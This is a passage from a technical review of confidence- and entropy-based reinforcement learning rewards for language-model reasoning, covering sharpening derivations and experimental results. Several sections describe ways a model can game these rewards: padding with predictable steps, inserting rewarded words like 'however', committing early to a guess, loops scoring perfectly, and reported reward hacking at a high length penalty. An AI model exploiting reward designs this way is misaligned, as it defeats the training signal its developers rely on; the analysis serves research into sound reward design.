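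The actual code may scale the score differently, because changing the denominator had a large effect. Dividing by T instead of log(T + 1) removes the incentive to write more, but average accuracy then fell to 48.6%, below the untrained model's 63.0%, even though only correct answers received the bonus. Responses averaged only 2,063 tokens. Jiang and colleagues attribute these results to unfair pressure on hard problems that need long reasoning. With this denominator, a correct response gets a larger bonus if its drops occur within fewer tokens.

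### An envelope that penalises late uncertainty

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, give a reason to distrust individual drops in entropy. Using solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, they tested whether the fall in entropy at a step could distinguish correct steps from those first errors. Across five models, AUC, a standard measure of classification, ranged from 0.49 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Other models had written the solutions, so the result might differ for text that a model generates itself. The test also used averages over whole steps, whereas ERR uses single tokens.

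Whole trajectories were more informative. Correct solutions generally ended at lower entropy than incorrect ones, although the decline was weaker for two Qwen3 models on two of the four datasets. Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the entropy at each step with the highest entropy from that step to the end:

E_t = max(H_t, H_(t+1), …, H_T)

Quality = 1 − (1 / (T log 20)) Σ_t E_t

The 20 is the number of most likely tokens used to calculate entropy. If entropy never rises, E_t equals H_t and the quality score is the same as the order measure above. If entropy rises late, the peak also penalizes every earlier step with lower entropy. Alternation scores 0.44, well below the 0.67 for steady descent.

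This blocks oscillation much more effectively than ETR or ERR does. An uncertain opening also lowers the reward instead of raising it. During training, Wei and colleagues divide responses into chunks of 50 tokens because they found blank lines unreliable when a model formats its output irregularly. Extra line breaks therefore can't create extra steps.

The formula gives a loop a perfect score of 1.00, and only the rule that wrong answers receive zero keeps loops from earning the highest reward. Predictable padding can also raise the score. Adding six zero-entropy steps to the steady descent increases its quality from 0.67 to 0.83, a gain of 25%.

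A separate factor penalises length by multiplying quality by exp(−λz), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a response exceeds its group's average length. With five rollouts, z is at most 2. At the usual λ of 0.05, the longest response therefore loses at most about 10%, which is less than the padding gained in this example. The formula allows such padding, but Wei and colleagues did not observe it.

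In the InfoDensity experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 36.5% to 50.8% average accuracy on the four benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues used, and its responses became 32% shorter. With ETR, the same model reached 47.5%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, InfoDensity was more accurate than ETR (72.2% against 68.0%), but it used 4,500 tokens per response to ETR's 2,800. On Qwen3-8B, ETR was a percentage point more accurate, but InfoDensity's responses were shorter.

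Wei and colleagues observed one failure, which they call reward hacking. When they raised λ to 0.5, validation accuracy fell to around 37%, compared with 57% to 60% at lower settings, and responses became extremely short. At that setting, an unusually short correct response can receive up to 2.7 times the reward of a correct response of average length. Here too, wrong answers received no reward, but training can still favor short, less accurate responses if the correct ones receive enough extra reward.

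### Counting and locating uncertain tokens

A reward can also depend on how many uncertain tokens a response contains. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a count to control how long a model reasons about text and images. A token counts if its entropy is in the top 5% of the current batch and it is on a fixed list of reasoning words, such as "however" and "therefore". Another part of the method averages entropy over a short window, because a single token is often uncertain for trivial reasons, such as a choice of punctuation.

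The desired count depends on difficulty, which Chen and colleagues estimate from how many of eight rollouts are correct. Six or more make a problem easy, and two or fewer make it hard. If N is the count and N* is the target for that level, the penalty for a wrong answer is λ_d × g, where

- g = max(0, N − N*) for easy problems
- g = |N − N*| for medium problems
- g = max(0, N* − N) for hard problems

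The penalty is meant to discourage excess reasoning on easy problems and insufficient reasoning on hard ones. As printed, it is always zero, because Chen and colleagues define N* as the batch average at each difficulty level and make λ_d proportional to the batch average minus N*. Their pseudo-code instead treats the weights as inputs, and an appendix says that responses to hard problems earn a bonus for high counts whether or not the answer is correct. The experiments presumably used a version in which the penalty was not always zero.

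Adding the entropy term to a GRPO baseline raised average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks from 53.4% to 55.2%. The complete method, which also relaxes the KL penalty around uncertain passages, reached 55.7%. After reinforcement learning, average response length rose from about 17,900 to 22,600 tokens on the 2025 AIME but fell from 332 to 279 on grade-school problems.

A bonus for high counts on hard problems would be easy to exploit. The word list excludes random symbols, but it also fixes which words are rewarded, so a model can raise its count by inserting "however" without changing its approach. A longer response also tends to have a higher count, because the cutoff is relative and some tokens are always in the top 5%. If all responses get longer, the batch average rises with them, so it provides no fixed limit. These exploits follow from the design, but Chen and colleagues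 do not report seeing them.

Pan, Chen and colleagues, in *Prototype Entropy Alignment*, use the positions of uncertain tokens instead of their number. They take the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, divide the response into ten equal parts and record what share of those tokens falls in each part. Clustering these ten-number profiles from good solutions by larger models produces a set of 15 prototypes. During training, the reward has three cases:

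- If a response's profile is close enough to a prototype, the reward is that prototype's quality score.
- If the profile is unfamiliar but a learned reward model rates the response highly, the reward is a fixed bonus.
- Otherwise, the response receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the nearest prototype.

The first case is the weak point, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right or the text makes sense. The profile also doesn't show how uncertain the model was, since even a response in which every token is nearly certain has a top 20%. The formula implies, though no reported result shows, that a regular loop would spread those tokens almost evenly and so could match any prototype with a fairly flat profile. Pan and colleagues report improvements on creative and general reasoning with this reward, and their best mathematics results when they combined it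 with a reward for correct answers.

### Following the answer instead of the entropy

Kongcheng Zhang and colleagues introduced CoVo, short for consistency and volatility, in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025). They sample several responses to a problem and collect the different final answers. Then they stop each response at successive points and, instead of measuring entropy, calculate how probable each candidate answer would be if the model had to answer at that point.

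Consistency is the fraction of those points at which the response's own final answer is the most probable candidate. Volatility is the position of the last point at which another candidate leads, as a fraction of the response's length. If a response has ten such points and its own answer leads at all but the second and sixth, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.6. The reward favours high consistency and low volatility, combines these values across responses with the same answer, and adds a bonus for exploration. It uses no reference answers, and the researchers report accuracy comparable to training with them.

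Committing to an answer early would earn this reward, though oscillating entropy wouldn't directly do so. A model could state a guess in its first sentence and repeat it, which would give a consistency near 1 and a volatility near 0 even if the guess were wrong. If every rollout ended in the same answer, there would be no competing candidate, so both scores would be perfect. These are again deductions from the definitions. The exploration bonus may discourage such uniformity, but it doesn't indicate which answer is correct.

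### Order parameters from physics

Physicists use an *order parameter* to tell one phase of a system from another. Magnetisation is the standard example. It is zero in hot iron, where the atoms' magnetic directions are random, and becomes non-zero as the iron cools and the directions align. Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models, and this work might seem to support using order as a reward.

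Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models*, varied the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random as it increases. Statistical properties of the generated text changed sharply at an intermediate temperature. The text had clear repetitive structure below that temperature and was incomprehensible above it. Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for abrupt changes without choosing an order parameter in advance. They measured the statistical distance between a model's output distributions at neighbouring settings, including temperatures and stages of training.

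Both methods detect where a model's behaviour changes, but neither shows which side of the change is better. In the temperature experiment, the more ordered side was the repetitive one, so a reward for order would have pushed the model towards repetition. The measurements also came from models that were not being trained to influence them.

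## Why optimising confidence concentrates probability on what the model already preferred

A confidence reward moves probability toward responses the model was already likely to give, an effect called *sharpening*. Suppose a model starts out giving responses A, B and C to a prompt with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward for each response is its log-probability. How far training shifts these probabilities depends on the KL penalty and on whether the log-probability is computed by a frozen copy of the starting model or by the model in training.

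### When a frozen copy computes the reward

With a frozen scorer, each response has a fixed reward, log π_ref(y), which is −0.69 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C. (The formulas here leave out the prompt x.) Training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[ log π_ref(y) ] − β KL(π || π_ref)

Without the penalty, the best policy would give A every time. With it, a standard result covers any fixed reward r. Multiply each π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β), rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, and call the result π*. The objective then equals a constant minus β KL(π || π*), so it is highest when π equals π*. If r is log π_ref, the multiplier is π_ref(y)^(1/β), and therefore

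π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) give this formula in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, and Tomihari and Sato (2026) also prove it in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, where they call the optimum the *power distribution*. At β = 0.5 the exponent is 3. The starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have cubes of 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each cube by their sum, 0.160, gives an optimum of about (0.78, 0.17, 0.05).

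Raising the probabilities to a power increases the ratios between them, but it keeps the responses in the same order and leaves zero probabilities at zero. Response A was 1.7 times as likely as response B before training and is 4.6 times as likely after it.

Averaging the log-probability over the T tokens of a response makes the sharpening much weaker for a given β if the KL penalty still applies to the whole response. When all responses have the same length, the exponent becomes 1 + 1/(βT). For 300 tokens and β = 0.5 that is 1.007, which is almost no sharpening. If the training code averages the penalty over tokens as well, T cancels and the exponent is 1 + 1/β, or 3 for the same β. The amount of sharpening therefore depends on whether the code averages the reward, the penalty, or both, as well as on β.

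### When the model in training scores itself

Most of the methods that train on log-probability or entropy use the current model as the scorer. The reward is then log π(y). Writing out the KL penalty and collecting terms gives

J(π) = (1 − β) E[ log π(y) ] + β E[ log π_ref(y) ]

What follows from this is a derivation made here, not a published theorem, though it needs only a few lines.

- If β is below 1, the first term is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when one response has all the probability. The second term is largest when that response is the one π_ref considers likeliest. Both terms are therefore at their maximum when the policy always gives A.
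- If β is exactly 1, the first term vanishes, and the second again puts everything on A.
- If β is above 1, the first term favours spread instead of concentration, and the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β − 1)).

There is a shorter way to see this. The average of log π equals the average of log π_ref plus KL(π || π_ref), so the objective is also

J(π) = E[ log π_ref(y) ] − (β − 1) KL(π || π_ref)

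This is the frozen-scorer objective with β − 1 in place of β, because self-scoring cancels one unit of the penalty. If β is below 1, the objective increases as the policy moves away from the reference model.

| β | Optimum with a frozen scorer | Optimum with self-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.996, 0.004, 0.000 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 1, 0, 0 |
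| 1.5 | 0.61, 0.26, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.27, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |

In practice, β is set far below 1. Agarwal and colleagues used 0.001, and Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty and so fits the formula only loosely, used 0.005. Agarwal and colleagues expanded their objective in a similar way and concluded that entropy minimisation dominates the gradient when β is below 1. They also used a validation set to stop training early, so their models need not have been close to the optimum. If the code averages the reward over T tokens but does not average the penalty, the critical value of β falls from 1 to 1/T, or about 0.003 for responses of 300 tokens.

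The derivation idealises training by treating the policy as a table in which every response has its own adjustable probability, using exact averages instead of estimates from a few rollouts, and assuming that optimisation reaches the global maximum. The last assumption matters because, for β below 1, every policy that always gives the same response is a local maximum, including the one that always gives C. Exact gradient steps from the reference, with a separate logit for each response, would keep A the most probable response throughout. With only a few rollouts per step, chance could make another response the most probable, and training would then reinforce that one.

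The derivation also keeps the reference model fixed. Some training runs replace it periodically, as DeepSeek-R1's did. If each round starts with a new reference, and a frozen copy of that reference computes the reward, the exponents multiply. At β = 0.5, the total exponent would be 3 after one round, 9 after two and 27 after three. Even β = 10, which changes the distribution very little in one round, gives a total exponent above 100 after 49 rounds.

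### Majority votes and the odds of the leading answer

A majority-vote reward needs a slightly different calculation because many responses share one answer. He and colleagues consider an idealised full update, which takes the policy all the way to the optimum for the current labels, with the KL penalty measured from the current policy. Before rescaling, this multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the others unchanged. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one full update gives

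new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds, where odds = p / (1 − p)

At β = 1 the factor is 2.72. A majority answer with a share of 0.60 has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by the factor three times raises the odds to 4.1, 11.1 and then 30.1, and the share to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97. The calculation is the same whether or not the majority answer is correct. If it is wrong and the right answer started with the remaining 0.40, the right answer's share falls to 0.20, 0.08 and then 0.03.

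He and colleagues prove that if this continues indefinitely, the majority answer's share converges to 1, and the final policy is the starting policy restricted to responses that end in that answer. Those responses keep their relative probabilities. In theory, then, a model trained with voting can still reach its one answer in many different ways, whereas a model trained on its own log-probability ends up producing a single text.

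The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same in every round, and that each update increases that answer's share by at least some minimum fraction of what a full update would achieve. With full updates, the probability left on other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, but real training takes partial steps and converges more slowly. The default training setup used by He and colleagues has no KL penalty, so the formula can't predict the speed of those runs, though probability still moves toward the majority answer.

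One experiment tested the prediction by training separately on each of four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The leading answers started with shares of 7% to 15%. After 50 steps their shares were between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the leading answer never changed on any of the problems. Another experiment took one majority vote on each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates with the winning answers as fixed labels. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The theorem does not predict this fall in accuracy, because it covers only the answer to the problem used in training.

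Whether the shift builds up from round to round depends on which model the penalty is measured against. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-training for vision-language models, analyses the same reward with a fixed reference model and finds that exact optimisation changes nothing after the first update. In the example, the share would go from 0.60 to 0.80 and stay there. If the majority answer is wrong, the right answer still falls below its initial probability, but more updates don't lower it further. The fixed reference gives less protection when β is small. At β = 0.001, the first full update multiplies the odds by e^1000.

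He and colleagues extend the argument to other intrinsic rewards in what they call a proof sketch. The sketch relies on more probable responses getting higher rewards. This holds for log-probability but not for token entropy, which they also include, because all one-token answers to a prompt have the same entropy. They exclude self-certainty for a related reason, but argue more informally that it also leads to concentrated distributions.

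### When the initial majority loses

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the leading answer never changes. He and colleagues justify this with the law of large numbers, arguing that with enough rollouts, the vote picks the model's most probable answer, and training then makes that answer more probable still. But their default setup uses eight rollouts. If two answers have true shares of 0.60 and 0.40, the less likely answer wins a vote of eight outright about 17% of the time and ties another 23%. With 64 votes, it wins about 4% of the time. A single lost vote can change the leader, since a full update at β = 1 toward the less likely answer would cut the leading answer's share from 0.60 to 0.36.

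On average the leader does gain. *Co-RL* (2026), which studies groups of models that label each other's data, proves this for two answers and an odd number of votes. An even split is an equilibrium, but an unstable one, and any lead tends to grow. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how often chance overturns the lead. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit, they prove that for small steps

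P(runner-up wins) ≈ P( Z > gap / (σ√η) )

Here Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two leading logits, η is the effective step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the noise and makes the runner-up less likely to win. In one of their simulations, with ten options, two close leaders and eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30% of the runs.

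In a neural network, the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers the logit of an unpopular answer also moves the logits of the two leading answers, and not always equally. If the leader is more closely tied to the unpopular answers than the runner-up is, its logit falls with theirs. Hwang and colleagues show that the runner-up can then win even without sampling noise, provided that the initial gap between the two is small. The law-of-large-numbers defence doesn't cover this case, because more votes only reduce errors in the vote.

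The theory was tested on multiple-choice questions with ten options, using three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, the effect of updating each answer on the others was measured and the outcome was simulated. These forecasts were better at predicting whether the initially most probable answer would win than a statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions had an answer that reached a probability of 0.95, and the model's answer did not change on any of them after that. The experiments used single-letter answers with no KL penalty and no written reasoning, so the exact probabilities may not apply to long solutions.

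The majority answer to a problem can also change when a model trains on many problems at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) followed 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems during majority-vote training. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them, and by step 20 it had become correct on 13 of those. That is about three times the rate at which majority answers differ between two halves of the same set of samples, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of the change. Updates from other problems are one possible cause, but Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that this influence between problems can also do harm.

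### Twenty-five problems, trained one at a time

He and colleagues picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each, so that other problems could not influence the result. The reward was the average log-probability that the model being trained assigned to its response. Each run lasted 100 epochs with eight rollouts at a time. They then checked the *greedy* answer, the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

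In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident in its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was right. The greedy answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct, even while the greedy answer was still wrong. In the one that got worse, the highest-reward rollout kept switching between correct and incorrect.

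The three flips can be consistent with sharpening, because greedy decoding doesn't always find the model's most probable response. Suppose a solution starts with "So" with probability 0.6 or "Let" with probability 0.4. After "So" there are three equally likely continuations, and after "Let" there is only one. Greedy decoding picks "So" and produces a response of probability 0.2, though the response starting with "Let" has probability 0.4. Cubing the whole-response probabilities and renormalising raises the "Let" response to 0.73, and greedy decoding now finds it. The greedy answer changes even though the most probable response stays the same. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response once its probability exceeds one half.

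The example also shows how sharpening differs from sampling at a low temperature. A lower temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately. With the same exponent of 3, it would raise the probability of "So" from 0.60 to 0.77, moving probability away from the likeliest complete response. Tomihari and Sato derive the size of this discrepancy in the general case. It depends on how spread out the possible continuations are after each token, which we can't determine from the current token's probabilities.

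The evidence is limited to twenty-five problems and one small model, and a reward averaged over length need not favour the most probable whole text. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect from the derivation.

### What the starting model has to contain

Sharpening can't supply knowledge the model lacks, but Huang and colleagues argue that it can help for computational reasons. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can be intractable. Training does that search in advance and stores the result in the weights. Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on nearly every prompt, it puts nearly all its probability on the response to which the base model gave the highest probability.

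The search works only if the base model produces that response often enough to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

1 / π_base(likeliest response)

If the likeliest response always has probability 0.01, the coefficient is 100, and it takes 100 samples on average to see that response once. In the worst case, any method that samples from the base model and evaluates the samples' probabilities provably needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most probable of N samples comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes do better.

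Their guarantee for reinforcement learning without exploration also requires a margin between the top response and the rest, and the power formula shows why. If A and B start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, making A 19 times as likely as B takes an exponent of about 5.8, which means a β of about 0.2. If they start at 0.31 and 0.30, it takes an exponent of about 90, which means a β of about 0.01.

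Coverage of the most likely response is a demanding condition for long texts, because even a good response has a tiny probability as a whole. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse a weaker version, in which a response only has to be nearly as probable as the most likely one. Neither version guarantees correct answers, because the theory assumes that the most probable responses are good.

Tomihari and Sato make that assumption into something measurable. Let α be the exponent, and let accuracy be the chance that a response sampled from the power distribution is correct. They prove that

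d(accuracy)/dα = covariance of correctness and log π_ref(y)

where the covariance is over responses sampled at the current α. More sharpening raises accuracy exactly when correct responses have a higher log-probability, on average, than incorrect ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same difference in averages to work out when sharpening helps and when it does harm.

Because the covariance depends on α, its sign can change as α increases. Suppose one wrong answer has probability 0.35, the right answer has 0.30, and 35 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. The right answer is much more probable than most of the wrong ones, so sharpening at first takes probability from those 35 answers and raises accuracy, from 30% at α = 1 to 42% at α = 2. By then they have little probability left, and further sharpening moves probability from the right answer to the wrong answer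 that started at 0.35. Accuracy falls to 39% at α = 3 and 18% at α = 10. Accuracy on a single prompt with a fixed scorer can therefore rise and then fall without any change in how the model writes.

Sampling experiments suggest that moderate sharpening helps capable models. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled approximately from the power distribution of a base model and, without further training, matched a model trained by reinforcement learning. Tomihari and Sato used the same procedure with α = 4 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51% to 71%. Lowering the temperature by the equivalent amount gave 68%. When they applied the procedure to a model with random weights, the log-probability of its responses rose but its accuracy stayed at zero.

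It is less clear that the power distribution itself causes the gains. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the usual samplers do not converge to it with a realistic amount of compute, and that choosing the best of several ordinary samples recovers most of the gain. When they fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution more closely, the improvements were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Tomihari and Sato report improvements for every combination of model and dataset they fine-tuned, but their training examples came from one of the samplers that Talwar and colleagues criticise. Both sets of results would make sense if the benefit came from selecting fairly probable responses, and moving the distribution all the way to the theoretical optimum added little.

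## Why confidence rewards often help at first, and what happens to calibration

In school and competition mathematics, a model's most probable responses are often correct, so making them more probable can raise accuracy. Early experiments that used confidence as the only reward achieved results close to those from training on reference answers.

### Gains without reference answers

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model (one without instruction tuning), on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They used the same training recipe with three rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two math tests and two coding tests.

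| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Reference answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |

On MATH-500, training with self-certainty as the reward achieved about three quarters of the gain from training with reference answers. On code, which was not in the training data, self-certainty did much better than reference answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it did better because it rewards the whole response, not only the final answer. Models trained with self-certainty often began to reason in ordinary language before writing code.

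The LiveCodeBench result depends heavily on the KL penalty's weight. The score was 15.3% with a weight of 0.005, but it fell to 9.0% with a weight of 0.0001 and 8.1% with a weight of zero, both slightly below the untrained model. MATH-500 accuracy stayed between 59.8% and 61.8% at every weight tried. In larger models, self-certainty had no clear advantage over reference answers on LiveCodeBench. It scored 19.0% against 20.0% at 7 billion parameters, and 30.0% against 29.6% at 14 billion.

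The mathematics gain also came very early. After ten updates, or 1,280 problems, the model trained on self-certainty scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly more than at the end of training. The model trained with reference answers scored 59.6% on MATH-500 after ten updates and kept improving.

RENT, the negative-entropy method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, improved results for five models on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of about five problems out of 30, and from 42.3% to 50.1% on 83 problems from the AMC, an easier competition. Its MATH-500 score rose from 76.2% to 82.3% in the paper's tables, though a chart shows a final score of 79.1%. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. That is a legitimate way to adapt a model to a known set of questions, but it doesn't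 measure how well the improvement carries over to new ones.

Agarwal and colleagues trained on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts and tested on separate benchmarks. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9% with the token-entropy reward and to 41.6% with the log-probability reward. GRPO with reference answers reached 42.1%, and RLOO, a similar algorithm with a different baseline, reached 43.9%. EM-FT, which lowers entropy directly, reached 40.2% with one response per prompt and about a thirteenth of the computation. On code, the token-entropy reward raised the average from 22.3% to 27.0%, compared with 25.4% for GRPO. However, the reinforcement learning runs relied on early stopping. If the validation score was accuracy, as it usually is, the decision to stop training still depended on correct answers.

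Majority voting produced the most striking gain. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 100 epochs on the 2024 AIME problems, using only its majority-vote answers as labels. Its single responses were then right 68.1% of the time on average, compared with 50.8% for a vote over 1,024 responses from the model before this training. If training had only made the model more likely to give the answer it already favored on each problem, single responses could at best have matched the original vote. Training must therefore have changed the leading answer on some problems from wrong to right.

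### Learning to present an answer

One explanation for the early gains is that the model learns to put its answers in the format the grader requires. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B by sorting its MATH-500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in that format.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
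| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that accepts only answers in the required format would count 28 more correct answers after 20 updates, although the model actually had two fewer. By update 40, the number of correct answers had fallen by 30. Zhang and colleagues give the final total as 235, apparently because they swapped the counts of right and wrong answers. They attribute the improvement in format partly to shorter responses, which let the model reach its boxed answer before the length limit.

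Zhao and colleagues used the same base model, training set and KL weight, so format probably explains much of their MATH-500 gain too. It would also explain why the gain came within ten updates.

Prabhudesai and colleagues anticipated this objection and trained a second set of models with a reward for correct format alone. RENT did better than the format reward in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME, the format reward raised accuracy from 11.0% to 13.9%, and RENT raised it to 27.0%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the format reward improved the score by 9.7 points and RENT improved it by 17.5.

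The control is imperfect because the format reward may not have fully fixed the model's formatting. After format training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 74.9% on MATH-500 but only 28.0% on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier. It was probably still losing marks for presentation on GSM8K, so RENT's 64.5% there could also be mostly due to better formatting. The AIME result is harder to attribute to formatting, since the instruction-tuned model already scored 78.0% on GSM8K before any training.

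The smallest model that Zhao and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a worse problem than bad formatting. It often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it scored 0.2% on GSM8K and 9.0% on MATH-500. After training on self-certainty, it scored 71.1% and 53.0%. The model could probably already do grade-school arithmetic, and training made it respond coherently, since it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic so quickly from its own confidence.

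If early gains come from fixing format and incoherence, instruction-tuned models should gain less, because they have fewer such faults. Zhang and colleagues found that these models improved little or got worse. They then averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in various proportions and trained each mixture on self-certainty. The base model and the mixtures that were 5%, 10% and 15% instruction-tuned improved clearly, but the 20% mixture and the instruction-tuned model did not.

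Zhang and colleagues attribute this to entropy, which was at least 0.489 in the models that improved and at most 0.436 in the others. But mixing the weights also changes how well a model follows instructions, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. In experiments by He and colleagues, base models with higher initial entropy collapsed sooner than versions fine-tuned on worked examples. High entropy may therefore indicate that a model has faults that are quick to fix, but not that it can keep improving.

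Some instruction-tuned models are exceptions to this rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved with RENT, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6% on competition mathematics with self-certainty as the reward, compared with 49.4% when the reward used reference answers.

### Rewards that carry no information

Many of these experiments use Qwen models, and some Qwen models improve on mathematics even when the reward is random. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy before training and the average of six runs afterwards.

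| Model | Before | After random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64% | 70% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66% | 74% |

A gain of several points on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a reward contains useful information, unless the same model fails to improve with random rewards. Zhao and colleagues ran this control on Qwen2.5-3B and found that random rewards severely damaged performance, so self-certainty had an effect on that model that random rewards did not.

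An earlier explanation for the effect of random rewards is GRPO's clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping might therefore favour what the model already tends to write, including test answers it has memorised. Chen and colleagues found little support for this. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often still improved when they turned clipping off.

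With random rewards, entropy fell when clipping was on and rose when it was off, and accuracy could improve in either case. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a project that trained a model only to increase its entropy. The model's performance rose at first and later collapsed. If both raising and lowering entropy can produce an early gain, lower entropy can't fully explain it.

Chen and colleagues explain the gains from random rewards by calculating how much useful signal the random labels destroy. If n of G responses are right, the expected loss is

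n(G − n) / G

For G = 16 responses, n(G − n)/G is 4 when n = 8 are right and 1.75 when n = 14 are right. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models suffer less damage and are more likely to improve. But n(G − n)/G is also the total signal that correct labels would have given, so random labels destroy all of it on average, however strong the model. A strong model loses less only because its signal was smaller to begin with. The calculation may help explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises.

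It is also unclear what role memorised test questions play. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't account for the gains because the distilled Llama model improved and the smaller Qwen model, which may be contaminated, did not. However, they also describe the Llama model's base model and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. Their results suggest that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain, but don't show that an uncontaminated model would improve.

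OLMo-2, whose training data is public, provides better evidence that confidence rewards don't depend on Qwen. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty to raise a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score on competition mathematics from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% using reference answers. Agarwal and colleagues saw smaller gains on Llama-3.1-8B than on Qwen, and suggested that this was because the Llama model started out less capable at mathematics. They also found that entropy minimisation brought no improvement on a task about predicting individual people's values, as we would expect where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

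### How wrong votes can push in the right direction

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, from October 2026, offers an explanation for how majority voting can correct answers that were wrong at the start, which none of the above explains. All prompts share one set of weights, and each update adds up the gradients from every prompt in a batch. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the combined effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the weights in the same direction.

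The paper splits the update from voting into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s) G_ref + E

G_ref is the update that the same responses would have produced if scored against reference answers. The number s measures how much voting shrinks G_ref, and E is the error perpendicular to G_ref. Shrinking the update is roughly like lowering the learning rate, so only E changes the direction of training.

Suppose each reward is flipped at random with probability ε. An average reward r then becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The constant ε disappears when training subtracts the group mean, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε) G_ref. Flipping 30% of the rewards shrinks the expected update to 40% of its length without changing its direction.

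Real voting errors aren't random flips, but they can cancel in a similar way. If the errors have no common direction, their sum grows like the square root of the number of prompts, whereas gradients with a common direction eventually add up in proportion to that number. For B prompts, of which a fraction ε have a wrong majority, the paper's formula for the relative size of E simplifies to

R² = ε / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

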